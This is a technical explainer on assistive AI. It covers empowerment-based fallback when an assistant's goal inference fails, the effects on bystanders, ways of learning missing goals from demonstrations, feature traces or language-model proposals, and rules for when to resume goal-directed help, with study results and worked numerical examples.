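Random simulations become a poor guide as a task gets more complex. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* replaces them with a method called ESR (Empowerment via Successor Representations), which learns from experience how much the person's actions affect what happens later. For each action, it estimates

log₂ [P(later state | person's action) / P(later state)]

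Both probabilities also depend on the current state and on what the assistant does. Suppose a person usually has a 20% chance of ending up in the left-hand room, and pressing a certain button raises this to 80%. When they press it and end up there, the score is log₂(80/20), or 2 bits. If they would have ended up there whatever they pressed, the score is 0. The average of these scores is the person's effective empowerment, and ESR trains the assistant to increase the total effective empowerment over time.

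The two probabilities would be difficult to estimate directly when the state is an image, so ESR trains neural networks to pick out the state that followed a given moment from states that followed other moments. One network uses the person's action and another does not, and the difference between their scores gives the logarithm above, apart from a constant.

The paper tested ESR in the cooking game Overcooked, with a simulated cook that imitates human players. The table gives the average reward in three kitchens.

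| Kitchen | ESR | Reward inference | Du and colleagues' method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

ESR did best in all three. In the cramped room, the other two trained assistants did worse than one that moved at random, so badly chosen help can be worse than no plan. In one recording, the ESR assistant waited for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another to the same pot, although a different pot was nearly full. It followed the cook's lead without a model of the recipe. The paper did not test ESR with real people, who might behave differently from the simulated cook.

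The paper also proves that effective empowerment sets a lower bound on the reward a person can expect. The proof assumes that possible goals are spread evenly, that the person can eventually reach every state, and that the assistant looks far enough ahead. The bound is an average over all those goals, so it doesn't guarantee a minimum reward for a particular person with an unusual goal.

Effective empowerment depends on what people actually do, so a completely predictable person has none. If the assistant's model predicts that the person beside the covered square always waits, learning that they waited adds no information, and their effective empowerment there is zero. Potential empowerment counts the moves they could make, so it is the better measure for deciding whether to uncover the square.

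Ellis and colleagues applied a related idea to the coding assistant described earlier, which writes predictable code and stops at real choices. To create training examples, they cut programs off at random points and used a language model to estimate how likely each following piece of text was. They kept the longest continuation whose combined probability stayed above a threshold. With a threshold of 80%, they would keep three pieces with probabilities of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.95, since the product is 0.91. If the next piece had a probability of 0.5, the product would fall to 0.46, so the example would end before that piece.

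In simulations with another language model as the programmer, this training raised the success rate on hard problems by an average of 192% over a baseline trained on the same programs without the stopping rule. In the 18-person study, participants accepted 8.08% of the assistant's suggestions, compared with 6.18% of the baseline's. They also deleted fewer characters per accepted suggestion (9.56 against 12.91), but did not rate the assistant's suggestions as significantly more relevant.

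The baseline in the human study was an untrained model with a length limit on its suggestions, so some of the improvement could have come from training on suitable code rather than from the stopping rule. All the tasks were competitive programming problems, in which much of the code follows familiar patterns.

This method relies on predicting what the programmer will write, although it does not explicitly infer a goal. If someone wants an unusual program that begins like a common one, the language model may assign a high probability to the wrong continuation. The assistant would then make the same kind of mistake as one that is certain of A.

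### When more options are the wrong kind of help

Some goals require a person to give up options. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a family that decides to have a child and then has fewer choices of holiday. An assistant that always protected their options would work against them. In the gridworld, someone might want to build a barrier out of blocks, and an empowerment assistant would keep taking it apart. The person's corrections would be the best evidence that the assistant is working against their goal, so it should stop if the person undoes the same action twice.

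Empowerment also counts options that nobody wants. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that an assistant that maximizes empowerment can choose an interface with great influence over irrelevant details instead of one that lets the person achieve every goal they might have. Suppose an assistant can give someone either a panel that produces 1,024 patterns of light or a lever that opens any of four rooms. The panel provides 10 bits of empowerment and the lever only 2, even if the person only wants to enter one of the rooms.

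They compare empowerment with a measure based on what people could achieve:

power = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

C(g) is the probability that the person would achieve g if they tried, and the sum covers a set of candidate goals. The exponent ζ, which is at least 1, sets how strongly the measure favours a few reliable options over many doubtful ones. If the candidate goals are the four rooms, the lever scores 2. The panel makes none of them achievable, so it scores minus infinity. In simulations with random environments, the measures were correlated but agreed on the best state only about half the time.

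As a fallback, this measure has the drawback of again needing a list of goals. The list can be much broader than the one used for goal inference, and the assistant does not have to decide which goal is right. But a goal missing from the list would still get no weight. Plain empowerment needs no list, but it values the light panel.

A proxy can introduce further errors. Suppose a person can reach two squares, ten steps apart. If both are equally likely, the variance of their final position is 25. For someone who can reach nine squares in a row, all equally likely, the variance is 6.7. The first person scores higher on the variance proxy, although they have 1 bit of empowerment and the second has 3.17.

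Random disturbances can also inflate this proxy. If gusts of wind could blow a spacecraft anywhere within a wide area, the variance is high even if the pilot's actions make no difference. True empowerment would be zero, because the actions carry no information about where the craft ends up. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their proxy assumes noise is low and similar in every state. In the gridworld, the proxy also occasionally led the assistant to block the goal. A designer could check a proxy against true empowerment in versions of the task small enough for exact calculation.

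### Effects on other people

An assistant that increases one person's options may reduce someone else's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, measured this in small gridworlds with a user, a bystander and an assistant that worked only for the user. They generated 400 layouts with walls and movable boxes, 100 for each of four levels of capability. In each layout they trained one assistant to maximise the user's empowerment and another to infer and help with the user's goal. The table shows how often the bystander ended up with less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

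| What the assistant could do | Empowerment | Goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The differences in the first two rows are not statistically significant, but those in the last two are. Switching from goal inference to empowerment would not obviously be worse for bystanders, and might help them when the assistant is powerful. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inference assistant froze the bystander because it treated their movements as interference with the user's goal. The empowerment assistant assumed the bystander would move at random when it calculated the user's options, so it had less reason to freeze the bystander.

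Empowerment still harmed the bystander in more than a quarter of layouts at every level of capability. In one layout, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, could not pull them back, and stood on the goal for the rest of the trial. In another, the bystander began trapped in a corner and the assistant left them there. This counts as a loss because a random assistant would sometimes have freed them. The percentages measure how often bystanders lost empowerment, not how much they lost.

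The researchers also tried an assistant that maximised the sum of both people's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had reduced the bystander's empowerment, the new one increased it in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user achieved significantly less. The new assistant also needs information about what the bystander can do, which becomes harder to get with each additional person.

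Another weakness of a plain sum is that it ignores how the total is divided. Taking 1 bit from a bystander who has only 1 and giving it to a user who has 4 leaves the sum unchanged. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proposes a long-term measure of human power that penalises inequality and risk, and would count such a transfer as a loss. The measure also covers a wide range of goals and can allow for people's limited rationality, so it needs a model of how they behave. A simpler safeguard for a temporary fallback would be to rule out any action that leaves a bystander with fewer reachable squares than before.

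### Whether the fallback shares the original error

The empowerment fallback doesn't use a list of goals, so a goal the designer forgot to list doesn't affect it. For example, the person waiting beside the covered square may want to go there. The assistant can represent the square and the block, and only the goal of reaching the square is missing from its list.

The fallback does share the error if the assistant's description of the world cannot express the goal. Suppose the person wants to switch on a lamp, a block is covering the switch, and the assistant records only people's positions. Uncovering the switch lets the person reach no new positions, so it adds no empowerment. If the assistant also recorded whether the lamp was on, uncovering the switch could add up to 1 bit, because each position could then occur with the lamp on or off. The same missing detail could cause both the wrong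 inference and the useless fallback. A designer can reduce this risk by calculating empowerment from a more detailed description of the world than the goal list uses, but the calculation then also counts more irrelevant options.

Goal inference and empowerment can also share a wrong model of what the person can do. Du and colleagues' gridworld assistant assumed the person could move into any free square next to them. An assistant that made the same assumption about a wheelchair user might clear a staircase leading to eight squares (3 bits) instead of a ramp leading to four (2 bits). The assumption would also spoil goal inference, because the user's detour to the ramp would look like a poor attempt to reach the top of the stairs. The assistant would detect the poor fit, switch to empowerment and clear the stairs.

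People's beliefs matter as well as their abilities. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) points out that actions that look like mistakes may be nearly optimal given what a person believes about how the world works. Estimating these beliefs from behaviour gave a more accurate model of people's intentions in simulations and in a study with 12 people. Someone who doesn't know that a door opens outwards, for example, may stand in front of it as if it were locked. An assistant that counts the room beyond as reachable would calculate that the person already has plenty of options.

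Unsteady control changes which help is best. Suppose a person can step in four directions, but 30% of their steps go in one of the three wrong directions, each equally often. Their one-step empowerment is 0.64 bits, and reducing the errors to 10% would raise it to 1.37 bits. An assistant that assumed perfect control would calculate 2 bits in both cases, so it would see no benefit in steadying the person's movements and might look for more obstacles to move. The Lunar Lander copilot's landing reward did not assume perfect control, and steadier flight was the help that most players could use.

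The assistant therefore needs to check whether the fallback is working. If it uncovers a square and the person still does not move, it may have misjudged what they want to change or what they can do. Repeating the calculation with the same model would probably give the same wrong answer. If the person can communicate, the assistant should ask an open question. Otherwise, it should stop making changes that are hard to undo and leave the person's controls alone.

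## Extending the goal set and returning to goal-directed help

An empowerment fallback should be temporary, because goal-directed help was faster in the gridworld when the short list included the person's goal. If the assistant learns nothing during the fallback, it will give the same wrong help the next time the person wants the same thing. The assistant should use the fallback to find the missing goal, then resume goal-directed help without returning to the wrong goal.

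### Learning a goal from demonstrations

Zurek and colleagues extend the goal set using demonstrations. When β is low for every known goal, their robot gives the person full control and asks them to demonstrate the task. It then uses inverse reinforcement learning to search for a cost function under which the demonstrated paths are close to optimal. The robot adds this cost function to the goal set and estimates β for it as it does for the other goals.

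In their study, 11 people demonstrated two tasks five times each, reaching for an unlisted goal and pouring from a cup, then did both again with the robot's help. They pressed fewer keys than with direct control (p < .0001) and moved more efficiently, measured by the arm's squared speed (p = .0054). For the simpler reaching task, the help reduced effort but did not improve accuracy or efficiency. Participants also rated the robot's help on both tasks much higher after it had learned them. They repeated the tasks they had just demonstrated, in a simulator, so the study does not show how well the learned goals would work in a different room.

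Demonstrations also take time. If each of the five takes a minute and the learned help saves 20 seconds per use, the person recovers the teaching time after 15 uses. That is reasonable for opening the fridge but not for a task they will do once. Jonnavittula and colleagues designed SARI around the important tasks that people repeat every day. SARI has no separate teaching phase, because the robot learns from the person's commands in every interaction.

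The fallback affects the quality of the demonstrations. Zurek and colleagues' robot stops helping, so the path it records is the person's own. An assistant that increases empowerment keeps moving things, and the person may walk through a gap only because the assistant opened it. The designer should record the layout at each step and compare the person's path with the routes open at the time. They should also recheck the threshold on β after adding each new goal, because a learned cost function may use a different scale.

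### Teaching a missing feature

Sometimes the assistant knows the task but not something the person cares about while doing it, such as keeping a cup away from a laptop. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) developed a way to teach a robot arm such missing features. When someone pushes the arm and the estimated β for the push is below a threshold, the robot asks for feature traces. For each trace, the person moves the arm from a place where the feature is strong to one where it is weak, for example from directly above the laptop to a comfortable distance away.

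The robot trains a neural network to give each position a value between 0 and 1, with values falling along each trace. Every pair of positions in a trace is a training example, so ten traces of 39 positions each provide 7,410 pairs. The robot adds the new feature to its model with an initial weight of zero. It then returns to the push it could not explain, updates the weights from it and plans a new path. A robot that dismissed the push would have learned nothing from it.

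Twelve people taught three features in a simulator, using ten traces per feature. Their features were far more accurate than untrained ones (p < .0001) and not significantly worse than those taught by experts (p = .0964). Bobu and colleagues then used these features to learn what the robot should do, and did so more accurately than a method that learned from experts' full demonstrations on a real arm (p < .0001).

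The participants were mostly young men with technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which feature to teach. In everyday use, the person pushing the arm has to work out the feature, which may be hard for something as vague as comfort. The network is also limited to what the robot records, which in this study was the positions of objects and joints and the orientation of the robot's hand. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) extends feature traces so that the person can move an object in the room instead of the arm.

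If the feature is already on the robot's list but the person neglected it in the demonstrations, the robot can ask about it by name. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) look for features that vary widely between demonstrations, since people tend to keep a feature steady when they are paying attention to it. They tested the request with 12 people and a real robot arm. When the robot named the neglected feature, three new demonstrations improved the learned reward by 0.021, where 1 is the full range of rewards among the test paths. When it asked for more demonstrations without an explanation, the learned reward got worse by 0.018.

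More demonstrations are therefore not always better, and a specific request can help. But the robot in this study always named the right feature, and all the features came from a known list. An assistant that doesn't know what is missing would have to start with an open question.

### Goals proposed by a language model

A language model can suggest goals without any demonstrations. Fu and colleagues treat the goal set as a particle filter, a collection of weighted guesses that are replaced over time. Each guess is a possible goal, such as opening the oven. The robot updates the weights with Bayes' rule as the person moves the joystick. Less often, it gives a language model a description of the scene and a history of completed and rejected goals, and asks for a new set of goals.

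The robot requests many proposals in parallel and groups those that mean the same thing. It goes through them one by one until the estimated coverage reaches 95%:

coverage = 1 − f₁/n

Here n is the number of proposals so far and f₁ is the number of goals the model has proposed exactly once. This is the Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next proposal will repeat an earlier one.

Suppose that, of 20 proposals, nine are to open the oven, six to pick up the sponge, four to pour coffee and one to close the cabinet. Coverage is 1 − 1/20, or 95%, so the robot stops. It drops the goal that appeared only once and gives the others starting weights of 9/19, 6/19 and 4/19, or 47%, 32% and 21%.

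The robot caps each weight at 0.95, gives no help if the person steers away from every goal, and takes only a 0.1 share of control once a weight exceeds 0.8.

The robot helps with a goal by running a short program that the language model writes. After the person completes a task, the robot reduces their path to a few waypoints, which the model uses to write or correct the program. The robot therefore also gains a program for helping with a new goal, although the person may have to complete the task alone the first time.

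In Fu and colleagues' study, 12 participants used a joystick to do household tasks in three scenes. The robot started with relevant skills for the first two scenes but none for the third, and it never received a list of the tasks. With its help, people succeeded about as often as with direct control and took about as long, although they spent less time steering. The robot's low share of control may explain the similar times. If the person lets go of the joystick, the arm moves at only a tenth of the speed the robot commands.

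In the third scene, participants did the tasks three times with this method, and all succeeded on the third attempt. They had also practised twice by then, so better programs may not explain all of the improvement.

### Two baselines that people disliked

Fu and colleagues compared their method with two recent systems that had done well in their own studies. None of the 12 participants chose either system as their favourite.

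*SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) blends a person's commands with those of a pretrained robot policy. In tests with 13 people and a real robot arm, its best version succeeded in 77.4% of trials, compared with 34.5% for direct control. In Fu and colleagues' study, participants told SAPS their goal aloud, but eight of the 12 still ranked it last. Users said it "often resisted their inputs".

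The blending rules may contribute to this. One version of SAPS sets the robot's share of control from the angle θ between the two commands:

robot's share = 1 / (1 + exp(−6 cos θ))

If the robot pulls at right angles to the person, cos θ is 0 and the robot still has half the control. A fixed equal blend has a similar weakness. It succeeded in 44% of trials in Zhou and colleagues' simulated tasks, the same as direct control, while a version that let the person take full control succeeded in 65.5%.

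The other baseline was *Casper* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025), which uses a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, to propose goals and choose one. When enough parallel calls to the model agree, the robot asks for confirmation and then does the whole step itself. In the *Casper* paper's study with 13 people, it succeeded in 88.9% of trials, compared with 76.4% for direct control. But users in Fu and colleagues' study said it "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal".

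The two studies used different tasks and models, which could explain some of the difference. After the person rejects a suggestion, Casper also pauses only until its next prediction. Asking for confirmation prevents the robot from acting on a wrong goal, but repeatedly asking about wrong goals is still a drawback.

### Why high coverage can miss the person's goal

Fu and colleagues' coverage estimate describes the goals that the language model proposes. It applies to people's goals only if people have each goal about as often as the model proposes it. Suppose ten common goals make up 95% of the model's proposals, but a particular person wants one of those ten only 70% of the time. Estimated coverage would be about 95%, but the person's true goal would be missing from the goal set in up to 30% of tasks.

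A narrow model can get a higher coverage estimate than a varied one. If its first two proposals are the same, f₁ is 0 and estimated coverage is 100%, even though the set contains only one goal. Dropping goals that appear only once also removes unusual ones. If the model proposes the person's goal 2% of the time, the chance that it appears at least twice in 20 proposals is only about 6%.

The starting weights have the same limitation. If 17 of 20 accepted proposals are for the same goal, that goal starts at 85%, so it passes the threshold for helping before the person has moved. Casper's agreement check doesn't avoid the problem either, because several calls to one model can return the same wrong goal.

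The designer needs data from people to measure how often the goal set includes what they want. After each task, the assistant could record whether the confirmed goal was in the set at the start. If it was missing in six of 40 tasks, the estimated rate of missing goals is 15%, with a standard error of about six percentage points. The switching rule in the previous section uses this rate, which was assumed there to be 5%.

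*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* uses people's labels more formally, through conformal prediction. Its options are candidate actions for a robot, plus "none of the above". For each labelled practice task, the system records 1 minus the lowest probability the model gave to any correct option. With 99 practice tasks and a target of 90%, it would use the 90th smallest of these scores as its limit. If that score were 0.93, the system would keep every option with a probability of at least 7%.

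If several options remain, the robot asks a question. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to step in and learns from what they do. The method guarantees that the retained options will include the right answer in at least 90% of new tasks, provided the new tasks resemble the practice ones, so labels from one household may not work in another. The same method could calibrate a list of proposed goals, but a designer would need examples in which the true goal was missing.

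### When to return

Once the goal set is larger, the assistant needs a rule for when to trust it again. If the same threshold controls both stopping and resuming goal-directed help, small changes in the evidence can make the assistant switch back and forth. *Uncertainty-based Arbitration of Human-Machine Shared Control* (2015) reports rapid changes of this kind when the person's and the machine's commands are far apart and no filter smooths the change. The commands are likely to be far apart when the assistant has the wrong goal.

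One remedy is to require stronger evidence to resume goal-directed help than to continue it. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) shows that such a gap between thresholds follows from the cost of switching. Let D be the extra future cost of leaving the machine in control instead of the person. Suppose a handover costs each side 1 and the person's attempts to override succeed half the time. The person should take over when D rises above 2, and the machine should take over again only when D falls below −2. Between those values, whoever has control should keep it.

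In a task controlling a quadrotor's altitude, this method performed better than leaving either side in control throughout. But it assumes that the person and the machine share a known objective, which fails when the person's goal is missing from the goal set. The result supports having a gap but doesn't establish how large the gap should be for an assistant.

A minimum time in fallback also prevents rapid switching. The Simplex architecture, used in safety-critical control, pairs a capable but unverified controller with a simpler one that engineers can verify. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a delivery robot. After switching to the simpler controller, the robot returns to the more capable one only when a fixed time has passed and its predicted next state is safe. The system stayed safe in simulation, and preliminary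 field tests supported this result. SAPS similarly prevents the policy from changing a real arm's gripper for up to five seconds after the person opens or closes it.

*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) uses a different condition and returns from the backup only if another switch to it is unlikely for several steps. The paper describes this rule as heuristic, since returning too early does not affect safety in that system. An assistant has less protection because its next alarm may take several moves, and it could put a block on the person's goal before then.

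The third rule is to discard the old goal posterior, which puts nearly all its probability on the wrong goal. Fu and colleagues' system does this in effect, because it gives every new goal set new starting weights. The simplest approach is to wait for the next task before resuming goal-directed help, as Zurek and colleagues' robot does after learning a new goal. Their study shows that help can work well after such a restart, but not whether resuming earlier would be better. No published study appears to have tested a gap, a minimum time or a reset separately in an assistant that resumes goal-directed help after the person's goal was missing from its goal set, so for now their settings are a matter of engineering judgement.

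### A return in the running example

Suppose again that goal A is far to the east, goal B is far to the west and β is 2. The person repeatedly takes three steps north and then one step east. With a threshold of 20, the alarm goes off at move 6, when the posterior for A is 98.2%. The assistant switches to empowerment, and a language model proposes goal C, far to the north. The assistant gives A, B and C equal probabilities and starts counting evidence again from move 7.

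The assistant resumes goal-directed help only when at least four moves have passed since the alarm, one goal has a posterior of at least 95%, and the new moves are at least 20 times as likely under that goal as under random movement. It would stop again if the new moves became 20 times as likely under random movement as under that goal.

| Move | Step | Posterior for C | Fit of C compared with random movement | Assistant |
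|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | North | 78.7% | 3.1 times as likely | Empowerment |
| 8 | East | 49.5% | 1.3 times as likely | Empowerment |
| 9 | North | 87.9% | 4.0 times as likely | Empowerment |
| 10 | North | 98.2% | 12.6 times as likely | Empowerment |
| 11 | North | 99.7% | 38.9 times as likely | Helps with C |

If the assistant had kept the old posterior and given C only 1%, A would have started at 97.2%. An assistant that resumed goal-directed help based on the posterior alone would have immediately gone back to helping with A.

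A reset is not enough if the language model fails to propose C. With only A and B on the list, the step east at move 8 would bring the probability of A back to 98.2%. But the moves since the alarm would never be more than 1.3 times as likely under A as under random movement, so the fit condition would keep the assistant in fallback.

The minimum time helps when the person makes a short detour. Suppose that, after the alarm, they take three steps east around an obstacle and then turn north. Those three steps are about 30 times as likely if the goal is A as they are under random movement, so without a minimum time the assistant would resume helping with A. After the fourth move, a step north, the ratio falls to 12.6 and the assistant keeps waiting.

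The assistant could return to goal-directed help sooner by applying the new goal set to the first six moves as well. C would then have a posterior of 99.97%, and the moves would be about 121 times as likely under C as under random movement. Bobu and colleagues' robot similarly reuses the push it could not explain. Reusing the moves is reasonable if C came from a list that the designer or model prepared before the person moved. If the model proposed C to explain the six moves, they cannot also be an independent test of C, and the assistant should wait for new ones.
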